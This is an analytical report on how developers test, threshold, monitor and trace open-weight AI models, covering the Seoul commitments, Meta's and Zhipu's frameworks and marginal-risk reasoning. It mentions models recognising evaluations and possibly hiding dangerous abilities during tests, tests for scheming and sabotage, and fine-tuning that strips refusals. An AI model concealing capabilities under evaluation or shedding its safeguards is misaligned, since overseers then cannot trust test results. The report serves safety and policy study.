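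In July 2026 the American start-up Thinking Machines reported in *A Safe Path to Open Weights* that it had run three sets of internal tests on two open-weight models, Inkling and Inkling-Small, before releasing them. One covered offensive hacking and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, including whether the models could apply their knowledge in realistic settings. Another covered direct requests for harmful content and misuse of the models as agents with access to tools. The third paired harmful prompts with similar-looking harmless ones, in 17 languages and in text, images and audio, which shows whether a model refuses harmful requests without also refusing harmless ones.

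Four outside organisations also tested Inkling before its release. Scale AI looked for violations of the company's rules for the model's behaviour. Handshake AI tested conversations with vulnerable users, on subjects such as suicide and eating disorders. FAR.AI tried to draw out dangerous abilities in weapons and hacking, and Apollo Research looked for scheming, sabotage and signs that the model could tell when it was being tested. None of them found abilities that would meaningfully increase real-world risk beyond what existing open-weight models allow. Those that tested safeguards did not find them meaningfully weaker than those of existing open-weight models.

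Thinking Machines then modified both models to comply with harmful requests and repeated the tests on weapons and hacking. The modified versions' results were still comparable to those of other open-weight models, and the company concluded that publishing the weights was unlikely to add material risk.

Thinking Machines' outside testing covered more subjects than OpenAI's study, but its worst-case test looks weaker. OpenAI removed refusals and trained its model to be better at biology and hacking, whereas Thinking Machines describes only versions that had stopped refusing. The company doesn't publish scores or name the models it used for comparison, so readers can't check its judgement that the results were "comparable".

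The choice of baseline is a bigger problem. Thinking Machines mainly asked whether Inkling was more dangerous than open-weight models already in circulation, and its post mentions no fixed level of danger that would have stopped the release. The company said that matching existing models isn't sufficient, and it considered whether Inkling's handling of images and sound, or the ease of customising it, would make misuse easier. But if every developer compares its model with the latest open release, each can honestly report a small increase in risk while the total risk keeps growing. Wallace and colleagues warned of this in 2025 and advised developers to consider absolute risk as well.

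The baseline has risen quickly since then. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, finds that the best open-weight models released since January 2026 have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months. A model that is no worse than the best open-weight model of mid-2026 could be far more capable than anything OpenAI used as a baseline in 2025.

### Meta's rules for open releases

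Under the April 2026 version of its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, Meta typically measures a frontier model's dangerous abilities before adding safeguards, however it plans to release the model. If it is considering publishing the weights, it also promises worst-case testing. It will assume that attackers can retrain the model, and it will train the model in the dangerous field to estimate the upper limit of its abilities. The same rules apply to hosted models that customers can fine-tune, which makes sense because those customers can also change the model's behaviour.

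The rules on hacking are the most concrete:

- Meta starts with simple puzzles, giving the model ten attempts at each. If it solves fewer than 75% in every category, Meta rates it "moderate or lower" and can stop there.
- If it reaches 75% in any category, Meta provisionally rates it "high" and will not deploy it in the planned way until it has run harder tests, such as an attack across several machines on a defended network.
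- One sign of a truly "high" risk is that the model completes a realistic attack on a corporate network from start to finish, in at least one of ten attempts, without setting off any alarms.

For an open release, Meta has to run these tests after fine-tuning the model to bring out its abilities, so a model that passes when tested for hosted use could still fail when tested for open release.

The rules on biology are harder to apply to open weights. For models above the lowest risk level, Meta gives an example of an acceptable result in which the model refuses or replies safely to at least 80% of a set of dangerous questions, and at least 40% when testers use known tricks to get round the refusals. These thresholds are informative about a hosted model, but a downloadable model would have to meet them even after an attacker had retrained it. In the example, Meta doesn't specify whether it would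 measure the results before or after retraining.

Meta also promises to publish a "preparedness report" for each frontier release, open or closed. The report has to include the results, the methods, how the model compares with similar ones, how much time and access the testers had, and the reasons for releasing it. Meta may remove trade secrets but must explain why, as far as it safely can. If it publishes the weights of a model it had previously only hosted, it has to update the report. This rule is sensible because the original tests may have assumed controls that no longer apply once people can download the model.

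However, the report only has to appear "in a timely manner in connection with the deployment", which could mean after the weights are public. Outsiders would then see the evidence too late to affect the decision to release them. Late reporting does little harm with a hosted model, since the company can still restrict it in response to criticism. Meta may have changed these rules in the later framework it applied to Muse Spark Open.

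### How far practice falls short

Researchers have argued for years that open releases need more testing than hosted ones. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger et al., 2023) recommended more thorough risk assessments for open releases, including extra red-teaming, because nobody can reverse the decision to publish the weights. Most developers have not followed this advice.

Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) argue in *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* that developers mostly test open-weight models with methods designed for hosted models, which don't account for the risks specific to open weights. They propose four criteria for evaluation in proportion to those risks. Of the 37 open-weight model families they checked, all released between the start of 2025 and April 2026, only one met all four criteria and most met none.

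The other 36 families are not necessarily dangerous. Some may be too weak to help an attacker much, and some developers may have run tests they never published. But outsiders can't credit a developer for tests they don't know about, and the White House and Seoul commitments both include public reporting.

Developers usually publish such a report as a model card, a document released with a model that describes its abilities, limits and safety tests. Many cards say little about what happens once someone modifies the model. Wallace and colleagues point out that the reports on Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama 3 estimated possible harm from how readily the released version refused unsafe requests. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *OpenAI's GPT-OSS Is Already Old News* (2025) that when Meta or DeepSeek released a model, neither company visibly asked what malicious fine-tuning could do to it.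 He called the gpt-oss card unique. Besides the worst-case results, OpenAI listed which of the outside experts' recommendations it had adopted and which it had not.

Cost probably explains part of the shortfall. To imitate a strong attacker, a company needs people and hardware for serious further training. OpenAI used the same training system it uses for its own leading models. A small developer can't match that, and demanding it for every minor release would be wasteful.

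Tse and colleagues suggest matching the testing effort to how a model compares with the best closed models. A model that exceeds them would get the most intensive testing and an outside audit, one that equals them would get standardised tests, and one well below them would get lighter checks. This is reasonable, but it leaves out the most important case, the best open-weight models, which are about four months behind and so neither equal to the best closed models nor well below them. The guidance is also only a recommendation, even for Zhipu, which helped write it.

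### What outsiders can check

Publishing the weights partly makes up for a thin report, because outsiders can do the missing tests themselves. For *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) compared dangerous abilities with and without safeguards in models from Meta's Llama 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 families, ranging from half a billion to 405 billion weights. The difference grew with model size. Other researchers can use the same tools on newer models, but they could make this comparison on a hosted model only if the host allowed fine-tuning.

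Public weights also make results easier to repeat because a downloaded file stays the same. A host can change its model at any time, so a researcher who repeats a test a month later may be testing something different. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) lists fixed versions and repeatable attack tests among the advantages of evaluating open-weight models.

Researchers can also look inside the model, which helps with a problem that affects all safety testing. Models can often tell a test from real use, and might hide dangerous abilities during tests. An earlier study had found that a single 70-billion-weight model could recognise tests. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (Chaudhary, Su and colleagues, 2025) examined models of different sizes and found that this ability grows predictably with scale. If so, developers should trust reassuring test results less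 as their models get larger.

A model's score also depends on how someone runs it. Willison (2025), in *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers*, discusses a benchmark in which the testing firm Artificial Analysis gave gpt-oss-120b the same mathematics exam 32 times on each of several companies' servers and got surprisingly different results between companies. Someone else running the same weights may therefore get a higher or lower score than the developer did.

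Outsiders can't check every open-weight model. Casper and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, note that there are a great many models, that many are built differently, and that new ones keep appearing. Worst-case tests are especially expensive because the tester has to retrain each model. Even Hugging Face struggles to identify models that break its rules.

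Most outside checks also come after the weights are public, when a bad result can no longer prevent the release. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page reported that Zhipu's GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks. The fixes were public but had not yet reached users. The model produced attacks for six Firefox releases, for roughly $1,000 each. Zhipu had given vetted security partners access before publishing the weights. Even after release, the finding gives browser makers a reason to deliver fixes faster.

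### What testing before release cannot cover

Even an excellent test can't include tools that nobody has invented yet. People keep finding ways to make existing models more useful, such as better software for planning long tasks or for dividing work among several copies. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) warns that such improvements can make an open-weight model much more capable than its first safety tests suggested.

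In the gpt-oss study, the model usually failed at hacking because of general weaknesses, such as wasting time on slow commands, misusing tools or abandoning a promising approach too early. Extra training in hacking did little to fix these problems, but better software around the model might. Wallace and colleagues used only simple set-ups, and they cite earlier work in which systems that kept track of progress and handed out subtasks did better. Their results are good evidence of what an attacker could do with gpt-oss in August 2025, but weaker evidence of what an attacker could do with the same weights today, because the available software may have improved.

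Meta's framework has the same limit. Meta instructs testers to account for tools "in the current ecosystem" that could strengthen the model, and they can hardly account for tools that don't exist yet. Tse and colleagues recommend new tests whenever a model's training, design, use of tools or form of release changes materially. The developer makes most of these changes itself. But if someone else publishes a better hacking tool that works with last year's weights, the developer may not hear of it, and a new test would only measure how much more dangerous the old model had become.

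Tests can show that a model is dangerous, but however thorough they are, they can't show that it is safe, a point that Zhang takes from the machine-learning professor David Krueger. This problem already affects hosted models. In February 2026, after extensive tests, Anthropic could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help a moderately resourced state programme to develop weapons of mass destruction. A developer that publishes its weights must rely on equally uncertain evidence to make a decision it can't reverse.

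## Risk thresholds and the promise not to release

In paragraph IV of the Seoul commitments, companies promised to turn this kind of uncertain evidence into a decision about release. Together with paragraphs II and III, in the copy kept by AGORA, it amounts to a procedure with four steps:

1. The company sets a threshold, the level at which it would consider a severe risk intolerable, and explains how it chose that level.
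2. It estimates the risk its model poses.
3. If the risk reaches the threshold, the company adds safeguards and estimates the residual risk.
4. It deploys the model only if it judges that the residual risk would stay below the threshold. If no safeguard can achieve that, it doesn't deploy the model at all.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says in its *Issue Brief* on safety frameworks that every framework in existence at the time included a promise to hold back a model until its safeguards were effective.

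Signatories choose their own thresholds, though they should consult trusted outsiders, including their governments where appropriate. They can define a threshold by what a model can do, its estimated risk, its safeguards or the setting in which people use it, as long as it is possible to tell whether a model has crossed the threshold. They also judge for themselves whether the residual risk is low enough.

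A developer that publishes its weights can follow all four steps before the upload, but it takes the last step only once, so its risk estimate has to hold for as long as anyone keeps a copy. The developer can also count only the safeguards that will still be in place when someone tries to misuse the model. That excludes everything that runs on a host's servers, and it is doubtful whether refusal training can be counted.

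### An illustration with invented numbers

Suppose a model without safeguards would cause r units of harm, and its safeguards prevent a fraction e of that harm wherever they are in place. Suppose also that a share s of the people who try to misuse the model obtain an unprotected copy. Those people cause rs units of harm. The rest cause r(1 − s)(1 − e), because the safeguards stop most of what they attempt. Adding the two gives the residual risk:

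r(1 − e(1 − s))

The table uses r = 100, safeguards that are 95% effective (e = 0.95) and a threshold of 10. All of these numbers are made up.

| Release | s | Residual risk | Value of r at which residual risk would reach 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted | 0 | 5 | 200 |
| Open, and few misusers get an unprotected copy | 0.2 | 24 | about 42 |
| Open, and most misusers get one | 0.8 | 81 | about 12 |
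| Open, and every misuser gets one | 1 | 100 | 10 |

A host could deploy this model and keep its promise, but an open releaser with s = 0.8 could not, even with the same safeguards and threshold. Making the safeguards more effective would hardly help, because even perfect ones would only reduce the residual risk from 81 to 80. The open releaser has to make the safeguards harder to remove, which lowers s, or publish a less dangerous model, which lowers r. If the safeguards are 95% effective, s would have to be below about 5% for this model to meet the threshold.

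Nobody can measure these quantities so precisely, and the formula leaves out several things. It treats all misusers as equally dangerous, but those who seek out an unprotected copy are probably more dangerous than average. Bengio and colleagues similarly write that many users lack the skill or incentive to remove safeguards, but that highly motivated malicious actors are a concern. The share s can also grow after release. It might be 0.2 in the first week and 0.8 a few months later, once somebody has published a derivative that never refuses. For a host, s isn't quite zero, because thieves could steal its weights.

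### Leaving a margin of safety

Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, recommend that some thresholds ignore safeguards, because attackers can get around or undo virtually all of them. In the illustration, this means assuming s is 1, so the residual risk is r. A company would then decide whether to publish based only on what the model can do without safeguards.

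They also recommend a margin of safety, especially for open weights. If a company sets its limit for weapons-related abilities at the level of a human expert, they suggest a limit perhaps halfway to that level for a model it plans to publish. This would be demanding. The modified gpt-oss beat human experts on OpenAI's questions about creating a biological threat, so it would have exceeded such a limit there.

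Raman and colleagues describe two ways of comparing an uncertain test result with a threshold. A developer can use the average improvement that the model gives people, or the upper end of the range of plausible values. They advise testing again with a larger sample if that range includes the threshold. A developer that publishes the weights has good reason to use the upper end, since it can't withdraw the model if the average turns out to understate the risk. Tse and colleagues add that estimates of residual risk are more uncertain for open-weight models than for hosted ones, and that developers should say so when they report them.

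Raman and colleagues recommend that developers stop when the increase in danger is "substantial," meaning more than detectable but less than severe. They want developers to look for small increases, and worry that a threshold set too low would discourage them from looking.

### From "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations"

Meta has published weights for years and has also published two versions of its thresholds. In the version from February 2025, Meta (2025) promised not to release a high-risk model externally. In the version from April 2026, it changed the instruction at every level:

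| Risk level | February 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | Stop development | Develop with mitigations |
| High | Do not release | Deploy with mitigations |
| Moderate (from 2026, "moderate or lower") | Release | Deploy |

This retreat is smaller in practice than it looks. Under the 2025 version, Meta's staff already had to add safeguards to a high-risk model to bring its risk down to moderate, and Meta could release moderate-risk models. The 2026 version explicitly allows Meta to deploy a high-risk model, but only if Meta has put safeguards in place and confirmed that they reduce the risk to that of a "moderate or lower" model. This condition is close to paragraph IV, which also concerns the risk that remains after safeguards.

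Still, the old label was easier for outsiders to check. If Meta released a model it had rated high-risk, the release contradicted the label unless the rating had since changed. Now outsiders have to work out whether the safeguards are good enough. Meta lists the new labels in its change log but doesn't explain there why it changed them, although signatories at Seoul agreed to explain such changes.

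Meta also made part of the framework stricter. In 2025 it counted a model as a critical risk only if the model would "uniquely enable" an attack, meaning that the attack would not happen without it. Hardly any model would meet that standard when several companies offer similar ones. Since 2026 Meta has mainly asked whether a model could "substantially contribute" to an attack as a material factor. More models should now count as dangerous, though the consequences of that rating sound milder.

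For open releases, the new instruction may have much the same effect as the old one, because the safeguards have to withstand attackers who can retrain the model. Meta's list of possible safeguards against hacking includes filters on inputs and outputs, strict rate limits, identity controls and logging, none of which would protect a downloaded copy. Unless Meta has safeguards that survive retraining, it can deploy a high-risk model only by hosting it.

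### What a refusal score means after retraining

The biology example in Meta's framework is the hardest part to apply to open weights. It sets a minimum of 80% safe responses on a test called BioTIER, and 40% under attack. Meta describes these numbers as illustrative and may raise them if the model's abilities or the form of deployment increase the risk.

The 40% figure's relevance to an open release depends on which attacks Meta includes. Meta refers to a "typical adversarial attack portfolio" and promises to list the attacks in its report on each model. If the portfolio contains only cleverly worded prompts, the score measures how the model responds to people who don't change its weights, not to an attacker who retrains it first. When OpenAI retrained gpt-oss as an attacker might, the model almost never refused.

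If the portfolio includes retraining, the score would be informative, but a model with ordinary refusal training would probably fail. Tse and colleagues cite research in which a few steps of fine-tuning could often remove refusals. Counting retraining as part of the portfolio fits the rest of the framework better, because Meta says that safeguards must withstand realistic attackers for the planned form of release.

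On that reading, though, the two percentages matter very little for open releases. They don't apply to a model whose risk is moderate or lower before safeguards, and a more dangerous model protected only by refusal training is unlikely to meet them once an attacker has retrained it. They could determine Meta's decision to publish a more dangerous model only if its safeguards were hard to train away.

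A score of 40% is low by itself, even for a hosted model, since attackers could get unsafe answers to as many as 60% of the questions. Meta requires other strong evidence that a model's safeguards work, and it can notice and respond to repeated attempts on its own servers. A refusal score from before retraining still helps estimate casual misuse by people who download the model and don't modify it. But Meta's thresholds are for catastrophic attacks, and the people planning those have the strongest reason to modify the model.

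### The zones and dimensions of Concordia AI and Z.AI

Concordia AI and Z.AI designed their November 2026 framework specifically for open weights. Tse and colleagues ask developers to consider four dimensions when setting a threshold:

- **Deployment environment:** where people use the model, for what, and under what oversight.
- **Threat source:** who or what could cause the harm, including criminals, careless users and faults in the model itself.
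- **Enabling capability:** what the model can do that a harmful plan would need, especially at the steps where such plans usually fail.
- **Societal resilience:** how well a society can withstand the harm and recover from it.

A model crosses the threshold when the environment, the threats and the capability together exceed what society can absorb. Tse and colleagues don't offer a formula for this. They recommend judging the three dimensions together instead of testing each one separately.

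Some argue that open-weight models need lower capability thresholds than hosted ones because publishing the weights makes the deployment environment less predictable and gives every kind of attacker access at once. The developer also has to account for abilities that fine-tuning could bring out.

Society can tolerate the same amount of harm from open releasers as from hosts, even though this may sound like a stricter standard for open releasers. In the illustration, the limit on residual risk was always 10. A host reached it with a model whose unprotected risk was 200, and an open releaser with s = 0.8 reached it with one whose unprotected risk was about 12.

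Societal resilience can strengthen the case for open weights. Defenders can run a published model on their own machines and adapt it to find weaknesses or respond to attacks, so Tse and colleagues think that thresholds for open models might rise over time. That depends on whether defences improve faster than the models and the attackers who use them. An open releaser also can't base its threshold only on the best-prepared countries, because published weights can reach every country, including those least able to defend themselves. A host, by contrast, can refuse to serve some countries, and Meta listed geographic blocking among its possible safeguards in 2025.

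After assessing the risk, the developer places the model in one of three zones:

| Zone | Residual risk | What the developer does |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Broadly acceptable, even for versions that others have stripped of safeguards or retrained to do harm | Publishes the weights with documentation, and follows the effects through whatever feedback it receives |
| Yellow | Tolerable only with further measures by the developer and by hosting platforms | Restricts or stages access, for example by admitting vetted researchers or offering the model through an API |
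| Red | Unacceptable | Suspends or postpones the release and evaluates the model again |

Open and hosted models differ most in the yellow zone. A host can manage a yellow-zone model with identity checks and filters, but an open releaser has to withhold the weights or limit who can get them. Only a green-zone model qualifies for unrestricted publication, so the threshold that matters for an open releaser under paragraph IV is the boundary between green and yellow. The model has to be on the green side even after hostile modification.

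Tse and colleagues give no numbers for that boundary, and they accept that developers with different risk tolerances will reach different conclusions about the same model. A developer could also find out after publication that its model belongs in the red zone. For that case, Tse and colleagues can only recommend responses by the wider ecosystem.

### Marginal risk

A developer might object that refusing to publish a dangerous model's weights achieves nothing if attackers can already get the same help elsewhere. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) developed this idea into a method in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. They define marginal risk as the extent to which open models increase the risk of deliberate misuse beyond what closed models or older technologies, such as web search, already allow. For example, an open model that gives accurate information about dangerous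 pathogens adds little risk if the same information is on Wikipedia.

Kapoor and colleagues' method has six steps. The analyst specifies the threat and the likely attackers, describes the risk that exists without open models, and describes the existing defences. The analyst then looks for evidence that open models add to the risk, considers how easily society could defend itself against any added risk, and states the remaining uncertainties and assumptions. When Kapoor and colleagues compared seven earlier studies of misuse with these steps, they found six incomplete. They stress that these six are insufficient on their own to show that open models increase the risk to society, but that this doesn't make them wrong.

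Using this method, Kapoor and colleagues found that marginal risk varied with the kind of misuse. They rated it as low for finding weaknesses in software automatically, because attackers had used automated tools for this long before language models, defenders could use the new models too, and nobody had shown that malicious users had succeeded with open models. By contrast, they found a considerable marginal risk for sexual images of real people made without their consent. People had long made such images with Photoshop, but they could now fine-tune an open image model to depict a particular person and share the fine-tuned model with others who had no technical skill. Many of these models could run on a phone or laptop, and there were already victims.

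The cybersecurity example also shows how quickly such a rating can go out of date. Kapoor and colleagues assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and that better models would not dramatically change the balance between attack and defence. Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could turn Firefox security fixes into working attacks. This doesn't contradict the 2024 rating, because exploiting a weakness is a different task from finding one, but a developer could hardly rely on that rating now.

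By January 2025, marginal risk had become the usual way to discuss open weights. The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes a high-level consensus that the risks of greater openness should be evaluated this way. However, Kapoor and colleagues warned that their method for assessing marginal risk isn't a complete guide to release decisions, because it doesn't weigh benefits against risks or cover dangers that nobody has thought of.

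### How small increases add up

The main problem with marginal risk is that each release raises the baseline for the next, as Wallace and colleagues warned. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that existing open models pose a risk of 5 units and every developer may publish a model that raises the total by up to 10%. If each release adds the full 10%, the total is about 9.7 after seven releases and 10.7 after the eighth, which is above a threshold of 10 although every developer followed the rule. Bengio and colleagues give the same warning in general terms.

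Raman and colleagues say that making open releases depend on comparisons with earlier open releases is "a slippery slope, and bad risk management policy." They think the problem is worse for open weights than for hosted models, because a company can withdraw a hosted model and the baseline can then fall again, but a published model stays available.

The marginal argument can still be right about any single decision. If the eighth developer had held back, the total would have been only slightly lower, at 9.7 instead of 10.7. If an equally dangerous model had already been available, holding back might have made no difference, and the public would have lost the benefits of the release. Marginal risk is a reasonable measure of what one developer's decision changes, but it works badly as the only rule for all developers because nobody is then responsible for the total.

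One remedy is a fixed baseline. In 2025 Meta's framework covered only outcomes that nobody could achieve "with existing tools and resources", which might have included AI models that other companies had already released. In 2026 Meta specified that the comparison is with a world "without access to general-purpose AI", so a rival's release can no longer remove a danger from Meta's list. OpenAI also uses a fixed baseline, the tools of 2021. With a fixed baseline, however, a developer may have to withhold a useful model that would add almost nothing to the danger. Tse and colleagues suggest a compromise in which developers compare each model with existing ones but also review periodically whether the overall trend calls for a different threshold.

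The Seoul signatories could probably choose a marginal threshold, because the text lets them consider any relevant risk factor. But paragraph IV refers to "pre-defined thresholds", and a limit that rises whenever a competitor publishes a stronger model is hardly pre-defined. Paragraph II also concerns the risks "posed by a model", not just the risks it adds to those already present. If a company has set an absolute threshold and its model exceeds it, the company has promised not to deploy that model. The text makes no exception for a model that is no worse than one people can already download.

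## Monitoring use and reporting incidents after release

A release decision rests on a forecast of how people will use the model, and the developer checks that forecast by monitoring what happens after release. Paragraph V of the Seoul text includes monitoring whether safeguards are adequate. A host can do this by observing its customers' use, but a developer that has published the weights depends mostly on what other people publish or report.

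### How a host monitors its model

Monitoring on a hosted service typically has five steps:

1. The host's servers record each request and reply, the account that sent the request, and the time.
2. Classifiers, which are programs that recognise certain kinds of content, flag exchanges that look dangerous, such as questions about growing a pathogen.
3. Other software looks for patterns in an account's history. Someone building an attack tool might ask for it in twenty harmless-looking pieces. A classifier might flag none of them, but the sequence can still give the plan away.
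4. An investigator reads the suspicious exchanges, looks for other accounts run by the same people, and decides whether they are planning an attack or, say, researching a novel.
5. In a serious case, the company closes the accounts and reports what it found to the police or another authority.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Technical Report on Mitigations* (2025) lists classifiers and end-user monitoring among the controls that the Forum's member companies use or are researching. These controls can produce a lot of evidence. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), in which the non-profit grades the leading AI companies, credits OpenAI with regularly reporting on malicious uses of its systems that it has disrupted.

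Hosts at least have logs of how their models are used, but they miss things too. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) summarises three workshops and 87 papers for CAISI, the American government's AI testing centre. One of its examples is Clio, a tool Anthropic uses to find patterns across conversations, which can't establish for certain what a user intended. Human reviewers may not keep up with the volume of use, and privacy law can prevent a company from sharing its logs.

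### Which step fails first

Logging is the first kind of monitoring to fail when the model runs on someone else's machine. A file of weights can't send usage data to the developer. The software that runs it could, but the machine's owner chooses that software and can disconnect the machine from the internet.

The developer can still publish a classifier to go with an open model, as IBM, Nvidia and Alibaba have done. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*, an overview from August 2025, warns that users can trivially disable such additions, though they help against accidents and unsophisticated misuse. Even if the classifier stays on, the developer can't use it to monitor the model, because its warnings go to whoever is running the model. The developer also has no account histories to search for patterns.

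A developer can investigate and report incidents without its own logs. The police might seize a computer with a modified model on it, or a researcher might find a modified model online. The developer can then use its own copy to test whether the model could have produced the output under investigation. But it can't start until someone else finds the evidence, and any record of what the attacker typed is on the attacker's machine.

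Rao and colleagues quote a workshop participant who called open-weight models "harder to monitor and impossible to retract." They list the difficulty of tracking these models' effects as a barrier but don't offer a solution. According to one paper they cite, a developer needs continuing resources to review how people use an open model. This is an obstacle for a company that earns nothing from the downloads.

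### What developers promise to monitor

In their safety frameworks, several companies that publish weights promise some kind of monitoring. The wording of each promise determines whether it covers downloaded copies.

Meta makes several such promises in the April 2026 version of its framework. On hacking, it promises to "monitor for malicious cyber usage and breaches in our mitigations across our products." This covers only Meta's own services, not downloaded copies, because Meta's definitions distinguish models released in "Meta products" from models whose weights it publishes.

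On chemical and biological weapons, Meta promises that after deployment it will "continue to monitor for the efficacy of our mitigations." Since Meta counts an open release as a type of deployment, this promise seems to include downloaded copies. It is easier to keep than a promise to monitor users, because Meta can try new attacks on its own copy and check whether anyone has published a version without safeguards. However, Meta states that some requirements don't apply to every type of deployment, so it could exclude open releases.

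Meta's promises about incidents fit open weights better. It promises to identify incidents "from both internal and external sources" and to report critical ones "as appropriate". It also promises to update its published report on any model involved in a major incident. Meta can keep these promises no matter whose computer the model was running on, as long as it hears about the incident. It lists better ways to monitor deployed models among the research it still has to do.

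xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026) says that the company manages risks after deployment, "including through post-market monitoring". Makers of medical devices use similar terms for collecting complaints and accident reports about products they have already sold. xAI could monitor downloaded copies in this sense too, since it wouldn't have to watch every copy. If xAI means that it watches how people use its models, it can do so only on its own service. A serious incident, which could involve a downloaded copy, may lead xAI to test a model again. But xAI promises its full yearly assessment for "frontier models", and its published weights belong to older Grok models, which may no longer count.

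The Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) quotes a promise by Google DeepMind to inform governments in some cases. If the company assesses that a model has reached one of its capability thresholds and poses an "unmitigated and material risk to overall public safety", it aims to share relevant information with the appropriate authorities where this would help safety. Google can keep this promise after publishing a Gemma model's weights because it can assess its own copy of the model. But it could also keep the promise without learning of any misuse. The institute found no information about a Google DeepMind framework for reporting serious incidents.

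In guidance that Zhipu helped write, Tse and colleagues recommend monitoring for green-zone models that clearly covers downloaded copies. But this monitoring involves only paying attention to whatever feedback the developer gets.

### Misuse on the developer's own service, and download counts

A developer that can't see how downloaded copies are used can look for indirect evidence. Tse and colleagues suggest studying abuse of comparable hosted models, monitoring derivatives that people have published, and sharing warnings with other organisations. They accept that these methods don't fully make up for being unable to monitor the copies, but think they can reveal kinds of misuse that the developer should take into account.

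Abuse of a hosted model is the easiest of these to study, because the developer already has the logs. If OpenAI catches a group using its hosted models to write scam messages, it can reasonably suspect that others are doing the same with gpt-oss.

However, misuse of the hosted version is a poor guide to total misuse. People who expect a host to catch them have a reason to download the model instead, and they are probably the people a developer most needs to know about. Some misuse also requires fine-tuning, so a host that doesn't offer it won't see that misuse.

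Download counts are also easy to get. Casper and colleagues, in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, put gpt-oss-120b at over 3 million downloads a month from Hugging Face alone. That figure isn't a count of new users, because a company might download the same file every time it sets up a new server, while a hosting company might download it once and serve thousands of customers. Nobody counts the copies that people pass on privately. A developer can use download counts to decide which of its models to examine first, but not to find out what anyone does with a model.

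### Scanning published derivatives

Scans of public repositories have produced much better evidence. According to Casper and colleagues, people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models to disable their safeguards, and researchers have found other versions adapted to malicious tasks. Modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making synthetic images of child sexual abuse.

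This kind of evidence is directly relevant to paragraph V. If someone has published a derivative that never refuses, the developer knows that its refusal training has been undone. It can find out how long after the release the derivative appeared and how often people download it, and test how much ability the derivative has kept. These findings would also help it estimate s, the proportion of would-be misusers in the earlier illustration who obtain an unprotected copy.

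A scan finds only what people choose to publish, so it will miss a skilled attacker who modifies a model and keeps it private. Finding a derivative without safeguards also doesn't prove that anyone has used it to do harm, since some people remove safeguards so they can write violent fiction or test their own networks. Developers could still do much more scanning than they do. A participant in one of the CAISI workshops said that many organisations don't monitor whether people are using fine-tuned models to generate child sexual abuse material.

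### Tracing a derivative to its base model

A developer can scan for derivatives of its own model only if it can recognise them, and people who publish derivatives don't always name the original. Researchers have developed two main ways to tell whether one model was derived from another.

One way to identify derivatives of a released model is to compare weights. Fine-tuning usually changes them only slightly, so a derivative remains much more similar to its base model than to an independently trained model. Casper and colleagues describe statistical tests for whether two models are related, and a method that reconstructs a family tree of models from their weights alone.

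A developer can also hide a mark in the model before release, either by training it to give an unusual reply to a secret prompt or by adding a faint pattern to the weights. (Watermarks in generated media are a separate technique for identifying images or text, not models.) Some of these marks are hard to remove, but they may not survive several modifications combined, or distillation, which is training a new model on the old one's outputs.

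Comparing two models takes little compute, but mapping all of Hugging Face with current methods would take millions of comparisons, and people may upload thousands of new models a day. Most methods also assume that each derivative has a single parent, so they don't work well on models made by merging several others. They can also wrongly identify two models as related, so a developer would need other evidence to accuse someone of breaking its licence.

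The UK AI Security Institute accepts that people can get round these techniques with some effort, but compares their usefulness to that of fingerprints in criminal investigations. It thinks the main obstacle is getting the platforms that distribute models to build in the techniques.

The comparison with fingerprints slightly overstates what tracing can do. A fingerprint identifies a person, but tracing a derivative to gpt-oss only identifies a model that anyone could have downloaded. Some marks can distinguish individual copies, so a developer could in principle mark each downloader's copy differently. But it would have to know who each downloader was, and the mark would still identify the first recipient even if someone else had misused the copy.

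Few developers seem to be trying any of this. Casper and colleagues checked the technical documents for ten of the most downloaded model families of 2025, including those from OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, IBM and Zhipu. None mentioned tracing. Some developers may trace derivatives without reporting it, but outsiders can't tell.

### Reports from outsiders and shared channels

Developers also learn about problems from outside researchers who test the public weights, as Epoch AI did with GLM-5.3. Companies that host the model can observe how their own customers use it, and repository operators can see what people upload, but this helps the developer only if they share what they find.

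Many people who notice a problem don't know where to report it. Participants in the CAISI workshops were unsure whether to report a model's bad behaviour to the same place as an ordinary security flaw. Rao and colleagues cite research suggesting that people won't report problems if the process is too burdensome or if they don't know it exists. A developer who publishes weights can fix this with little effort by publishing an address for reports and answering them.

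Even a good reporting system will find accidents and flaws more easily than deliberate misuse. A developer whose medical application gives dangerous advice has a reason to tell the company that made the underlying model. A fraudster has no such reason, and the victim usually can't tell whether a model wrote the message, let alone which one.

Shared channels could help by collecting reports from many sources. Several public databases already record AI incidents, but each uses its own criteria, and one workshop participant complained that they rely heavily on news coverage. Rao and colleagues also cite researchers who see the lack of a central body for reporting serious flaws as a gap.

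In August 2026 Nvidia and an industry group called the Open Secure AI Alliance proposed a draft system for reporting breaches, analysing them jointly and recommending what to do next. Channel Insider's *Open Secure AI Alliance Proposes SAFE Framework for AI Security Incidents* cites as background incidents during Anthropic's and OpenAI's own tests, when the companies were running the models themselves and could examine what had happened. If an incident involved a downloaded copy, a victim, a host or a researcher would have to notice it first. The system would then help most by getting the report to the developer and to others running the same model.

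### What a duty to report can still mean

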